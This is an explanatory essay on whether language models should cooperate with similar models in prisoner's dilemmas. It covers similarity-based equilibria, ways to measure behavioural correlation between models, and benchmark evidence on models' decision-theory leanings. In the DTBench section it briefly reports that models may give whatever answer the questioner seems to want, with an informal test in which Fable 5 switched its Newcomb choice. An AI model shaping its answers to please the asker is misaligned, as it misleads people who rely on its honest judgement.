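Kundu and colleagues give an example about two sellers, based on the traveler's dilemma. Each seller names a price of \$2, \$3, \$4 or \$5. If the prices are equal, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price gets that price plus \$2, and the other gets that same lower price minus \$2.

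If both charge \$2, a seller who raises its price to \$5 gets \$5 if the other follows, which has probability $b$, and nothing otherwise. The low price is therefore stable only if $5b \le 2$, or $b \le 0.4$. If both charge more than \$2, a seller who undercuts by a dollar gains a dollar if the other keeps its price and loses a dollar if the other follows. A higher price is therefore stable only if $b \ge 0.5$. When $b$ is between 0.4 and 0.5, sellers charging \$2 want to raise their prices and sellers charging more want to undercut, so no equilibrium exists, even if sellers can randomise.

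A variant of rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium for any $b$ strictly between 0 and 1. A win is worth 2, a loss −2 and a tie 1 to each player. If both players always choose rock, a player who switches to paper gets 2 if the other stays and 1 if the other follows, which is better on average than the 1 it had. If both players randomise, they often fail to tie. A player can then do better by settling on one action, because the other might settle on the same one, and they would then always tie. Always choosing rock is stable at $b = 1$, but not at any $b$ below 1.

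An evidential reasoner in such a game still has a best choice given its beliefs about the other player, but there is no shared strategy that both players could expect each other to follow. This is a real weakness if the concept is meant to specify what rational players do, but a smaller one if it is meant to describe how language models reason. Kundu and colleagues mainly want to describe that reasoning, and they compare the concept's predictions with the choices of models that they told how similar the other player was.

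Where an equilibrium does exist, high similarity guarantees that it is nearly as good as the best strategy the players could share. With two players, each gets at least

$$u(s^*, s^*) - R(1-b)$$

where $s^*$ is the best shared strategy and $R$ is the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. The reason is simple. If both players were doing much worse than this, one of them could switch to $s^*$. The other would join with probability $b$, which gives them the best shared payoff, and if it didn't join, the player who switched would be at most $R$ points below that.

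In the standard matrix $R$ is 3, so at $b = 0.9$ the bound guarantees each player 1.7 points, and they actually get 2. At $b = 0.6$ the bound is only 0.8, which is less than mutual defection pays, even though mutual cooperation is already the only equilibrium. The bound is more useful for complicated games where nobody can work out the equilibria directly.

### The same formula as a moral preference

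The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull arrived at the same formula from a different direction. In *Homo Moralis* (2013), they describe a person who cares partly about their own payoff, given what the other player does, and partly about what their payoff would be if the other player did the same as they do. The second part resembles Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone acted as you do. If the weight on it is $\kappa$, which they call the degree of morality, a person who uses strategy $s'$ against strategy $s$ has the utility

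$$(1 - \kappa)\, u(s', s) + \kappa\, u(s', s')$$

For two players, the b-similarity condition comes down to the same expression. A player's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities with which the other player acts, so the payoff from a switch that the other player might join can be split into two parts:

$$u\big(s',\; b s' + (1-b)s\big) = (1-b)\, u(s', s) + b\, u(s', s')$$

When $\kappa = b$, the two are identical, so the strategies that two players with similarity value $b$ would share are exactly those that two players with degree of morality $b$ would share.

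This makes the two kinds of player hard to tell apart. A model that thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will follow its choice cooperates in the standard matrix. So does a model that doesn't believe in any link but gives 60% of its weight to the Kantian question. The difference appears when they learn that the other player is nothing like them. The first model should start defecting, while the second has no reason to change. (Neither is altruistic, since neither gives any weight to the other player's points.)

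Alger and Weibull also find that when individuals can't see each other's preferences, evolution favours a degree of morality equal to how assortative the matching is, which is the biological counterpart of $\Delta$. Selection can thus produce individuals who behave as if they were reasoning evidentially about a link of the right strength.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Causal reasoners reject any of these equilibria that is not also a Nash equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) avoids the dispute by moving the choice to an earlier stage. In its model, two people, called principals, each submit a policy to play the game for them. Each policy receives a number indicating how different the two policies are and chooses an act based on that number.

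A principal who submits a different policy changes the number that the other policy receives, and so may change that policy's action. This is an ordinary causal effect, so causal and evidential reasoners can agree about which policy to submit. The equilibria here are Nash equilibria of the game between the principals.

The simplest useful policy cooperates if the reported difference is at or below a threshold and defects otherwise. Suppose the reported difference is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each policy and uniformly between 0 and 1. If both principals choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and the noise never exceeds the threshold, so both policies always cooperate.

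Suppose one principal lowers its threshold to 0.75, hoping to defect a little more often. The gap is now 0.25. Its own policy cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.5, which happens half the time. The other policy, whose threshold is still 1, cooperates if the noise is at most 0.75, which happens three quarters of the time. The principal has reduced its own policy's chance of cooperating by 50 percentage points and the other's by 25.

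Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much cooperation gives the other player. If each player gives up 1 point to give the other 3, the principal gains 0.5 of a point from its own extra defections and loses 0.75 from the other player's. Its payoff falls from 3 to 2.75, so it should have kept the threshold at 1. In the standard matrix, where cooperation gives the other player 2 points, the gain and the loss are both 0.5 and the principal breaks even. The other policy's cooperation falls half as fast as the principal's own, and one half is the threshold for $\Delta$ in that matrix, so principals who reason causally make the same calculation as an agent that reasons evidentially.

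Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, at the standard payoffs, if the noise instead has a bell-shaped distribution, the two thresholds must be equal and no higher than the noise's most likely value. If the distribution is also symmetrical, the policies cooperate at most half the time.

### What a similarity signal can support

Each player can guarantee itself a certain payoff whatever the other player does. In the standard matrix this is 1 point, since a player can always defect. The main theorem in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* shows that, if the signal can take any form, an outcome can be an equilibrium if and only if it gives each player at least this guaranteed payoff.

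This covers mutual cooperation, but also some very unequal outcomes. For example, if one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time, the first averages 1.33 points and the second 2.33, both above 1. The proof uses a signal that is 0 if the other principal submitted exactly the expected policy and 1 otherwise, together with policies that punish a 1. This signal works much like CliqueBot, which cooperates only with programs identical to itself, and has little to do with similarity in the usual sense.

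A second theorem shows that more natural signals lead to fairer results. It applies to symmetric games with additively decomposable payoffs, such as those in the standard matrix. The signal must treat both players alike, and no policy may appear more similar to a given policy than a copy of it does. A player must also be able to look as different as possible whatever strategy it plays. Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium, unless another equilibrium is better for both. If one player were getting less, its principal could submit a copy of the other's policy.

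The theorem doesn't cover how two principals would find a cooperative equilibrium, and the experiments in the same paper suggest that they often wouldn't. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which full mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and full mutual defection gave each −5. The networks took turns learning the best reply to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection. This is unsurprising, since a policy of cooperating with similar players helps a player only if the other player already has such a policy.

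The researchers then gave each network preliminary training, in which it learned to do well both against a copy of itself and against randomly generated opponents. When the networks were then trained against each other, 26 of 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little closer to full cooperation than to full defection. The two players' payoffs usually differed by very little, consistent with the second theorem. But the networks had cooperated almost fully at the end of the preliminary training, and they partly unlearned this cooperation while training against each other.

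These networks learned only this game, so the results are weak evidence of how a language model would respond to a similarity score. They do show that cooperation between similar players can persist through training that rewards each player only for its own payoff, if something other than that training starts it.

### Agents that predict themselves

Both of these approaches need someone to supply the similarity value or the signal, whereas the agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe work out the similarity themselves. Each of these *embedded* agents uses a single model to predict its own acts together with everything else, and treats those acts as evidence about the world it is in.

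The measure of similarity is how much the agent's own policy would reveal about the rest of the world. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\nu$ the rest of the world, including the other agents' policies, and $w$ the agent's initial probabilities. The average similarity is the mutual information between the two:

$$I(\pi; \nu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\, w(\nu)}\right]$$

It is zero when learning $\pi$ would tell the agent nothing about $\nu$. Meulemans and colleagues show that the agent then behaves just like an ordinary one that treats its policy as separate from the world, and that such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium when they meet repeatedly.

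Mutual information is a poor guide to whether to cooperate, although it is a natural measure of how much two policies have in common. The table shows examples for a single prisoner's dilemma, where the only policies are cooperating and defecting.

| The agent's beliefs | Mutual information (bits) | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each player equally likely to do either, independently | 0 | 0 |
| Each equally likely to do either, and they match 75% of the time | 0.19 | 0.5 |
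| Each equally likely to do either, and they always match | 1 | 1 |
| Each equally likely to do either, and they never match | 1 | −1 |
| Each 99% likely to cooperate, and they always match | 0.08 | 1 |

To decide what to do, an agent needs its conditional probabilities, not just the mutual information between its choice and the other player's. The mutual information is as high with a perfect opposite as with a perfect copy, because in both cases one player's choice reveals the other's. And it is low when the agent is already nearly sure what both players will do, even if the other player is an exact copy.

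### Embedded equilibria

When two agents both cooperate, neither can check whether the other would still have cooperated if it had defected. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents all know one another's policies and use the same probability distribution over how those policies might depend on each other. When an agent considers an act that its policy rules out, such as defecting when its policy is to cooperate, it uses this distribution to predict how the others would act.

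Mutual cooperation in the standard matrix is an embedded equilibrium if the shared distribution assigns a probability of at least one half to the other player defecting, given that the agent defects. Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium, because the shared distribution can always treat the players as independent. The distribution plays the same role as $b$ in Kundu and colleagues' work, but it can describe much more complicated links between players, including ones that are stronger in one direction than the other.

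A *subjective* embedded equilibrium instead lets each agent respond to its own beliefs, as long as those beliefs match what happens. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but some subjective equilibria produce behaviour that no embedded equilibrium could. For ordinary agents in repeated games, by contrast, any behaviour that is stable under subjective beliefs is also the behaviour of some Nash equilibrium.

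Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents approach the subjective version of embedded equilibrium when they play the same game repeatedly and can see each other's past acts. If the agents also all started with the same probabilities, their behaviour gets close to that of a full embedded equilibrium. Two instances of one model might nearly meet that condition, but models from different developers are less likely to. For them, the theorem guarantees only the subjective version, which may be mutual defection.

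The guarantee is nearly empty outside simple repeated games. If the agents also have to learn the payoffs, *any* set of deterministic policies is a subjective equilibrium for some beliefs. For example, an agent might be convinced that any new action would be disastrous, and so never try anything that could prove it wrong.

An agent can also cooperate because of a false belief. Suppose an ordinary agent, one that doesn't treat its acts as evidence, thinks the other player may be a device that copies its current move. After enough rounds of matching moves, it concludes that cooperating *causes* the other player to cooperate. It then behaves just like an embedded agent facing its twin, although the two players' simultaneous choices have no effect on each other.

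### The grain of truth

The convergence theorem requires each agent to have initially given nonzero probability to the true description of the world. This assumption, called a *grain of truth*, is very hard to satisfy because that description includes how the agents reason about one another.

Suppose agent A has a list of policies that agent B might follow, and B has a similar list for A. A works out its best response to its list. B has a grain of truth only if that response is on B's list, so we add it. But B's best response may now be different, and it may no longer be on A's list. Adding it can change A's best response again, and so on. The agents need lists that already contain the best responses to those lists.

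Meulemans and colleagues show that such lists exist, but only for idealised agents with access to an *oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. No real computer can be such an oracle. The theorem therefore shows that similar agents can, in principle, coherently predict each other, but it does not establish how close a language model could come to doing so.

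### Does simplicity imply similarity?

Even when the grain of truth condition holds, the outcome depends on the agents' initial probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that use a *Solomonoff prior*, which gives a description of the world a weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. They prove that such agents always expect some similarity, in the sense of positive mutual information, whichever programming language the agents use to measure length.

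In the repeated game between identical agents, each agent starts with a probability $\alpha$ that it faces a copy of itself. One argument for a large $\alpha$ is based on simplicity, since a world with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

This supports a large $\alpha$ less than it seems to. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent. Adding an exact copy to the description takes only a few more bits, while adding a different agent might take another 1,000. The copy is therefore far more probable than any *particular* different agent. But there can be about $2^{1000}$ different agents with descriptions of that length, and their combined probability may be as great as the copy's. How the total probability divides between copies and different agents depends on details such as how briefly the chosen language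 can express "the same again".

Positive mutual information doesn't guarantee a useful link either. Meulemans and colleagues note that an agent's beliefs about itself and the world can be strongly coupled and still lead to exactly the same predictions as uncoupled beliefs.

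## Estimating the link from measured behaviour

A developer could try to estimate the link between two particular models from data, by giving both the same problems and comparing what they do. Neither an assumed similarity value nor a preference for simple descriptions provides such an estimate. Language models suit this approach better than people do, because a developer can run them thousands of times without their remembering earlier runs. To estimate $\Delta$, the data have to show how the other model's choices differ between cases where the deciding model cooperates and cases where it defects. Researchers built most existing measures of similarity for other purposes, and few come close to measuring this difference.

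### Agreement on benchmarks

Kundu and colleagues computed similarity scores for pairs drawn from five models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B. They picked 150 questions at random from each of four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and counted how often two models gave the same answer. Two models that answered at random would also agree sometimes, at a rate $c$ that depends on the format of the questions. An observed agreement rate $A$ therefore represents a fraction $(A - c)/(1 - c)$ of the agreement possible beyond chance. The last column gives this fraction for an agreement rate of 80%.

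| Benchmark | Content | Agreement between random answers | 80% agreement, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIT | Personality, through everyday situations | 24.9% | 0.73 |
| MoralChoice | Choices between two actions | 49.4% | 0.60 |
| Newcomb-like problems | Decision theory | 34.1% | 0.70 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert mathematics, economics and computer science | 0% | 0.80 |

The agreement rates on the first three benchmarks were all between 62% and 99%. They were lower on the expert exam.

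None of these rates estimates $\Delta$, even after the correction. MoralChoice includes deliberately easy questions, such as whether a surgeon should follow procedure or make a critical mistake. Any two sensible models will agree on that, however differently they treat a stranger in a prisoner's dilemma. On the exam, by contrast, two models can disagree about hard mathematics and still reason identically about a game with four outcomes. If both learned to answer every exam question correctly, their agreement would rise to 100% without any change in how they play.

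The Newcomb-like problems are the most relevant of the four, since one of them is about a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies. But the set also contains questions with right answers, so two models can agree partly because both are competent. And two models that would cooperate with exact copies of themselves may still disagree about whether to cooperate with each other.

Kundu and colleagues also designed a measure that uses the dilemma itself. Each model states its probability of cooperating at every reported level of similarity from 0% to 100%, and the score compares the two models' probabilities. They left this measure out when they computed real scores, to save money. It would at least compare the right kind of decision, but a model in an actual game knows which level it has been told. If a reasoner knows that two models both always defect at 20% and both always cooperate at 90%,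 then at either level one model's choice gives it no further evidence about the other's.

### A model's own judgement of the other

When Kundu and colleagues had models rate one another from 0 to 100 after reading each other's answers and explanations, the ratings were again between 62% and 99%, this time including those based on the exam. Ratings were similar when the models read only the explanations. When they read only the answers, their ratings on the personality questions dropped sharply.

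The agreement rates varied mainly with the benchmark, but the ratings varied mainly with which model was judging. This is a reason to doubt the ratings, because if they tracked real links, the same judge should rate different models quite differently, unless those models are all about equally close to it. A high rating may mostly reflect the judge's tendency to rate models highly.

The scale is also a problem because its ratings aren't probabilities. The instructions defined 50 as "moderately similar" and 100 as nearly identical, so an evidential reasoner can't turn a rating of 85 into values for $p$ and $q$. Asking the judge to predict the other model's choices in new dilemmas would be more useful, because a developer could check the predictions.

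### Shared mistakes

Questions with right answers make capable models look alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, note that two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, simply because both are usually right. They start from an existing correction for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

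Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. If both models are 90% accurate, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. If they match on 90% of questions, $\kappa$ is only 0.44. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

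This correction can be adapted to estimate $\Delta$ by replacing "right" and "wrong" with "cooperate" and "defect", and accuracy with each model's rate of cooperation. If the two models cooperate equally often, $\kappa$ then equals $\Delta$ for a reasoner that knows nothing about the particular case. The formula has to be applied to choices in dilemmas instead of exam answers.

Another way to avoid the problem is to look only at mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

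Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but only by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger, after allowing for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When both were wrong, one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

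The rate of shared mistakes is good evidence that models from different developers are alike. It suggests shared training data or shared habits rather than good reasoning, because two models that both get a question wrong need not pick the same wrong answer (though some wrong answers are more tempting than others). But the rate leaves out every question that either model got right, and a dilemma has no agreed right answer to sort the cases by. The rate can therefore justify a higher initial guess at $\Delta$, but we can't calculate $\Delta$ from it.

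Two models' agreement on a questionnaire, where nothing depends on matching, may also differ from their agreement in a game where points depend on it. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) separates the similarity that models show by default from the similarity they show when payoffs depend on it. The models in the study were already very similar by default, and they adjusted their similarity when the game rewarded matching. They were worse than people at staying different when the game rewarded difference.

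### Similarity inside the models

A developer with access to two models' weights can also compare how they process text. Potter, Eisape and colleagues did this for 23 models with publicly available weights in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026). The models came from eight families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model the same texts and recorded its internal activity at every layer. They then used a standard measure, centered kernel alignment, to give each pair of models a score between 0 and 1. The score is high if texts that one model represents similarly are also represented similarly by the other.

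A shared developer or family name did not reliably indicate that two models were similar. Models from the same family were usually more alike than models from different families, but the lowest similarity score, 0.106, was between two sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

All 276 pairs, including each model paired with itself, then played four games. The researchers fitted a regression that gave each model its own general level of success, so that a pair wouldn't look cooperative just because one member was good at the game. The effects below are the predicted improvement as similarity, measured on general text, goes from 0 to 1.

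| Game | What counted as success | Effect of similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | Guessing the partner's secret word from a one-word hint | +88.2% |
| Public goods | Money after five rounds of contributing to a shared pot | +34.8% |
| Divide a dollar | Money after five rounds of demanding a share, with nothing paid if the demands exceed a dollar | +29.9% |
| Number guessing | Closeness to two thirds of the average guess | +4.5% |

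No pair covers the full range from 0 to 1. Word guessing improved by about 66% between the lowest and highest scores that occurred.

The public goods game is the closest to a prisoner's dilemma. The pot grows by 30% and is split equally, so each dollar contributed costs the contributor 35 cents and gives the other player 65. In a single round, a selfish evidential reasoner would contribute if $\Delta$ were above 0.54, which is close to the threshold in the standard matrix. But the models played five rounds and saw each other's choices and reasoning after each one, so similar models may have understood each other better or responded better to each other's moves.

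Potter and colleagues' checks support this reading. In the public goods game, representational similarity still predicted higher earnings after they controlled for the gap between the two models' contributions, and the gap itself had no clear effect. So similar models didn't do better just by making the same choices. Similarity in the early layers predicted success best, which the researchers interpret as a sign that a shared grasp of words and meanings matters most. That would explain the large effect in word guessing, where the players' interests don't conflict.

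Representational similarity predicted cooperation more reliably than model family, size or a shared tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces). It is a useful clue that a developer can compute before two models interact, but there is no known way to convert it into $\Delta$. Two models could represent a dilemma in almost the same way and differ only in a late stage of training that taught one of them to defect.

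### Similar skill, different cooperation

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* suggests that this possibility is real. Its 25 models, tested across 38 games, were very alike in some respects. The coefficient of variation, which is the typical spread between models as a fraction of the average, was only 0.06 for success at coordinating and 0.11 for depth of strategic reasoning. But the highest rate of cooperation was 48 times the lowest. The paper attributes the similar strategic competence to similar training text, and the differences in cooperation to each company's later training.

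Average cooperation rates can rule out a strong link, though they can't establish one. The two extremes are 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. These rates come from ten-round games, but suppose they also held across a set of single-round dilemmas. Even if GPT-5 Nano cooperated only in dilemmas where Claude also did, it would cooperate in 2% of those ($1.5/71.5$), so $\Delta$ for Claude could be at most 0.02. For GPT-5 Nano, $\Delta$ could be at most 0.29, because Claude would cooperate in at least 71% of the dilemmas in which GPT-5 Nano defected. Both limits are well below one half, and they apply to a reasoner that knows only the rates.

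In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after the other player had cooperated in the previous round, and 4.5% of the time after it had defected. The difference, 0.88, measures Claude's response to a move it had already seen. It is easy to mistake for $\Delta$ because it has the same form, and as a value of $\Delta$ it would be far above the threshold. Because Claude responds this way, a player that wants it to cooperate next round has an ordinary causal reason to cooperate now. A single-round game has no earlier move to respond to, so the 0.88 doesn't measure whether two simultaneous choices are linked.

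A record of play is better evidence of how similar two models are if they never played each other. In experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, as Kundu and colleagues describe them, agents inferred similarity either from their history together or from how each had played against the same scripted opponents. Using scripted opponents rules out retaliation between the two models as an explanation for their matching behaviour. But the games are still repeated, so much of what the models share may be a way of responding to earlier moves.

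### How much of the correlation counts

If a developer finds that two models' choices are correlated across many problems, some of that correlation may only reflect differences between the problems. Researchers disagree about how much of it to remove.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) measured how strongly different models' successes and failures on large question sets were correlated, with and without adjusting for question difficulty. The adjustment sharply reduced the correlations, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Models had looked alike because they all succeeded on easy questions and failed on hard ones.

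*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives a starker example, in which models made rough numerical estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Across questions, the errors in two separate answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two different models. After the researchers subtracted the model's average error on each question in each run, the correlation between answers from the same model was between −0.010 and 0.032. Repeated answers from one model therefore varied independently around a shared error.

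For an evidential reasoner, whether the link between two instances of one model is 0.906 or zero depends on what the reasoner knows. A model that is about to answer has read the question but usually doesn't know which way models like it will err, so its own answer is evidence about the other's. Someone who has already seen a hundred of the model's answers to that question knows the shared mistake, so one more answer gives them almost no new evidence.

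For dilemmas, this means a developer should remove only the part of the correlation that the deciding model can already foresee. Removing nothing makes the link look too strong, because the model can read the prompt and may know that a friendly story tends to produce cooperation. Removing everything the prompt explains would also be wrong, because a model can read a prompt without knowing what it will decide.

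### A proposed test

The following test is only a proposal. A developer writes a few hundred versions of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, then runs models A and B separately on every version, so neither can respond to the other. The developer records how often B cooperates in the versions where A cooperates and in those where A defects.

The versions have to produce some variation in A's choices. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, so the plain game won't provide this variation. Two such models agree every time, but there are no cases of cooperation from which to estimate $p$. The developer could vary the story, the language and the arguments in the prompt. *More at Stake* (2026) reports that payoffs and language strongly affect how models behave in cooperation problems, so changing the wording can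 probably produce enough variation while the payoffs stay fixed.

Next, the developer groups the versions by what A could predict about its own choice before making it, perhaps using a forecasting method like that of Za and colleagues. The developer then has to estimate $\Delta$ separately within each group. A related technique fits each model's expected behaviour, subtracts it from the measured behaviour and correlates what is left between models. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) includes a measure of this type for models' failures, which subtracts the effect of task difficulty.

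Suppose there are 200 versions. Half have friendly wording and half have competitive wording, and A knows that it tends to cooperate in the first case and defect in the second. These are invented results:

| Versions | Both cooperate | Only A cooperates | Only B cooperates | Both defect | $p$ | $q$ | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 friendly | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
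| 100 competitive | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| All 200 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Over all 200 versions, $\Delta$ is 0.6, which would be enough for EDT to recommend cooperating in the standard matrix. But A can see which wording it has been given. Among the friendly versions, cooperating is worth 1.75 points and defecting is worth 2. Among the competitive versions, the values are 1 and 1.25. In both cases $\Delta$ is 0.375, so A should defect unless its help is worth more than about 2.7 times what A gives up to provide it. The agreement rate is 80% in every row, so it does not reflect the drop in $\Delta$.

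The estimate is also imprecise, because it depends heavily on the rarer choice and A defected in only 20 of the friendly versions. If we treat the versions as independent and combine the two groups, a 95% confidence interval for $\Delta$ runs from roughly 0.21 to 0.54, which includes the threshold of one half. About 350 versions would be enough to exclude that threshold if the proportions stayed the same. The developer would need prompts that differ substantially, because lightly reworded copies of one prompt wouldn't count as separate versions.

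The developer can learn more by changing one consideration at a time. For example, some versions could contain a good argument for cooperating, while otherwise identical versions also contain a fact that defeats it. If both models cooperate when the argument holds and defect when it is defeated, that is evidence of reasoning convergence. If both cooperate in response to the friendly tone even when the argument is defeated, they probably just share a habit. Both patterns contribute to $\Delta$, but A may be able to predict its response to a tone much more easily than the conclusion of an argument it hasn't finished.

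A could also learn something partway through its reasoning that the sorting missed. The developer can test this by stopping A partway, letting it finish many times from that point, and measuring how much its final choice varies. If the choice never varies, the test can't estimate the link that remains. B's behaviour in the versions where A defected may then be a poor guide to what B would do if A defected here, after reasoning that had seemed to lead firmly to cooperation.

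The choice of versions is a harder problem. Adding some prompts on which everyone cooperates and others on which everyone defects will raise the overall $\Delta$, and sorting corrects for this only if the forecasts are good. A real encounter will also differ from every version in the test, so someone has to judge which versions resemble it, and two careful developers could disagree.

The result would not stay valid for long either. The large changes in cooperation between generations of OpenAI's and Google's models suggest that a developer should repeat the test after each update to either model. Publishing the detailed results could also remove the link, as any reliable evaluation can if A reads it. To preserve the link, a developer could tell the models the estimated $\Delta$ but withhold the cooperation rates behind it.

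## Which decision theory current models favour, and how training changes it

A counterpart that follows CDT will defect whatever the reasoner does and however alike the two are, so it contributes nothing to $\Delta$. Let $e$ be the chance that the other model gives real weight to evidential arguments. $\Delta$ can't exceed $e$, even if every such model would always match the reasoner's choice. At the standard payoffs, a reasoner that thinks $e$ is below one half should therefore defect, without needing to know anything else about how similar the two models are.

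### A benchmark for decision theory

Most of the evidence about $e$ comes from DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about cases like Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) divides the questions into two groups. The 407 capability questions, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case, have right answers. The other 130 measure attitudes, usually by asking what the agent in the case should do.

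One attitude question is about a company facing blackmail. The company may be about to suffer a scandal that would cost it \$150 million. A perfect predictor sends it a letter demanding \$100 million only if either there is no scandal and the company will pay, or there is a scandal and the company won't pay. The question is whether the company should pay once it has received the letter.

If the company pays, there must be no scandal, so it loses \$100 million. If it refuses, there must be a scandal, so it loses \$150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal and so just adds \$100 million to the company's losses.

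Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly in results published by Cooper and colleagues in August 2026. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, random guessing would score 40% and the ceiling is close to 100%. A model that scores 98% knows what each theory recommends, so if it gives a causal answer to an attitude question, it probably isn't confused about the theories.

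### More capable models lean away from CDT

When Oesterheld and others introduced the questions in 2024, they found that models with higher capability scores also gave more answers that agree with EDT. The pattern has continued, and it is remarkably tight for Anthropic's models. These are the correlations between a model's preference for EDT's answers over CDT's and three other things:

| | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models |
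|---|---|---|
| DTBench capability score | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| TextArena score, a broader measure of capability | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Release date | 0.97 (flagship models only) | 0.45 |

Across all the models tested, the correlation with DTBench capability is 0.8, and leaving out Anthropic's lowers it only to 0.78.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards, reports the same pattern. Anthropic also varied how much computation each model could spend before answering. With more of it, models both understood the theories better and agreed with EDT more often. (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, has no decision theory evaluation.)

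The 0.97 correlation between capability and preference for EDT is less informative than it looks, because both have risen steadily across Anthropic's successive models. Anything else that changed steadily at Anthropic over the same period would correlate with that preference about as well.

Nobody has established why more capable models favour EDT more. The benchmark's developers tested one possible explanation, that all models lean towards EDT equally and the more capable ones are just better at working out what it recommends. If that fully explained the pattern, a model's score on the capability questions about a scenario should predict its attitude to that scenario, and its general capability should not improve the prediction. But they found that general capability still helped to predict the attitude.

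The training text may also matter. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in decision theory, about nine times as many respondents favoured taking one box in Newcomb's problem as favoured taking two. Later Claude models may have learned more from that forum or from writing influenced by it, and other companies' models may have picked up the same views through distillation from Claude. Alternatively, developers may be training more teams of agents that succeed or fail together, which would reward cooperation between copies. Or the arguments against CDT may be good, and more capable models may be better at appreciating them, though causal decision theorists would probably reject that explanation.

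Models may also be giving the answer the person asking seems to want. In one informal test, Fable 5 took both boxes when asked normally, but took one when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

These explanations have different consequences for a reasoner estimating $e$. If models lean towards EDT because of shared text or distillation, a reasoner that finds itself leaning that way has some evidence that models from other companies do too. If models are mostly guessing what the questioner wants, the lean may not affect how they play a game in which nobody is asking for their philosophical opinion.

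### EDT or FDT?

FDT usually recommends the "EDT" answer on DTBench too, since both theories recommend taking one box and cooperating with a copy. The blackmail question is one of the few exceptions. An agent following FDT considers the policy of paying whenever such a letter arrives. That policy doesn't prevent any scandals, and it makes the company a target for letters when there is no scandal. So FDT recommends refusing, as CDT does.

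Mythos 5 refused too. Anthropic found 102 transcripts in which the model worked out what FDT or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose that answer 10 times. Models also tend to name FDT when asked directly which theory is correct. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each did so 100 times out of 100.

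FDT doesn't explain every departure from EDT, though. Emery Cooper, who checked the benchmark's answers, counted 17 questions on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, didn't fully agree with EDT, excluding questions that also measure something else. Cooper thought that EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of the 17, so the model was departing from both theories on those. One of the 13 was a disguised smoking lesion problem, in which the model chose the equivalent of not smoking, although FDT and EDT with the tickle defence both recommend smoking.

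For exact copies it often makes no difference which of the two theories a model follows. It can matter a lot when the counterpart is a different model:

| The counterpart | EDT in the standard matrix | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| A copy whose tendency is unknown | Cooperate if $\Delta$ exceeds one half | Cooperate |
| A copy whose exact rate of cooperation is known | Defect | Cooperate |
| A different model with the same trained habits but different reasoning | Cooperate if $\Delta$ exceeds one half | Defect |
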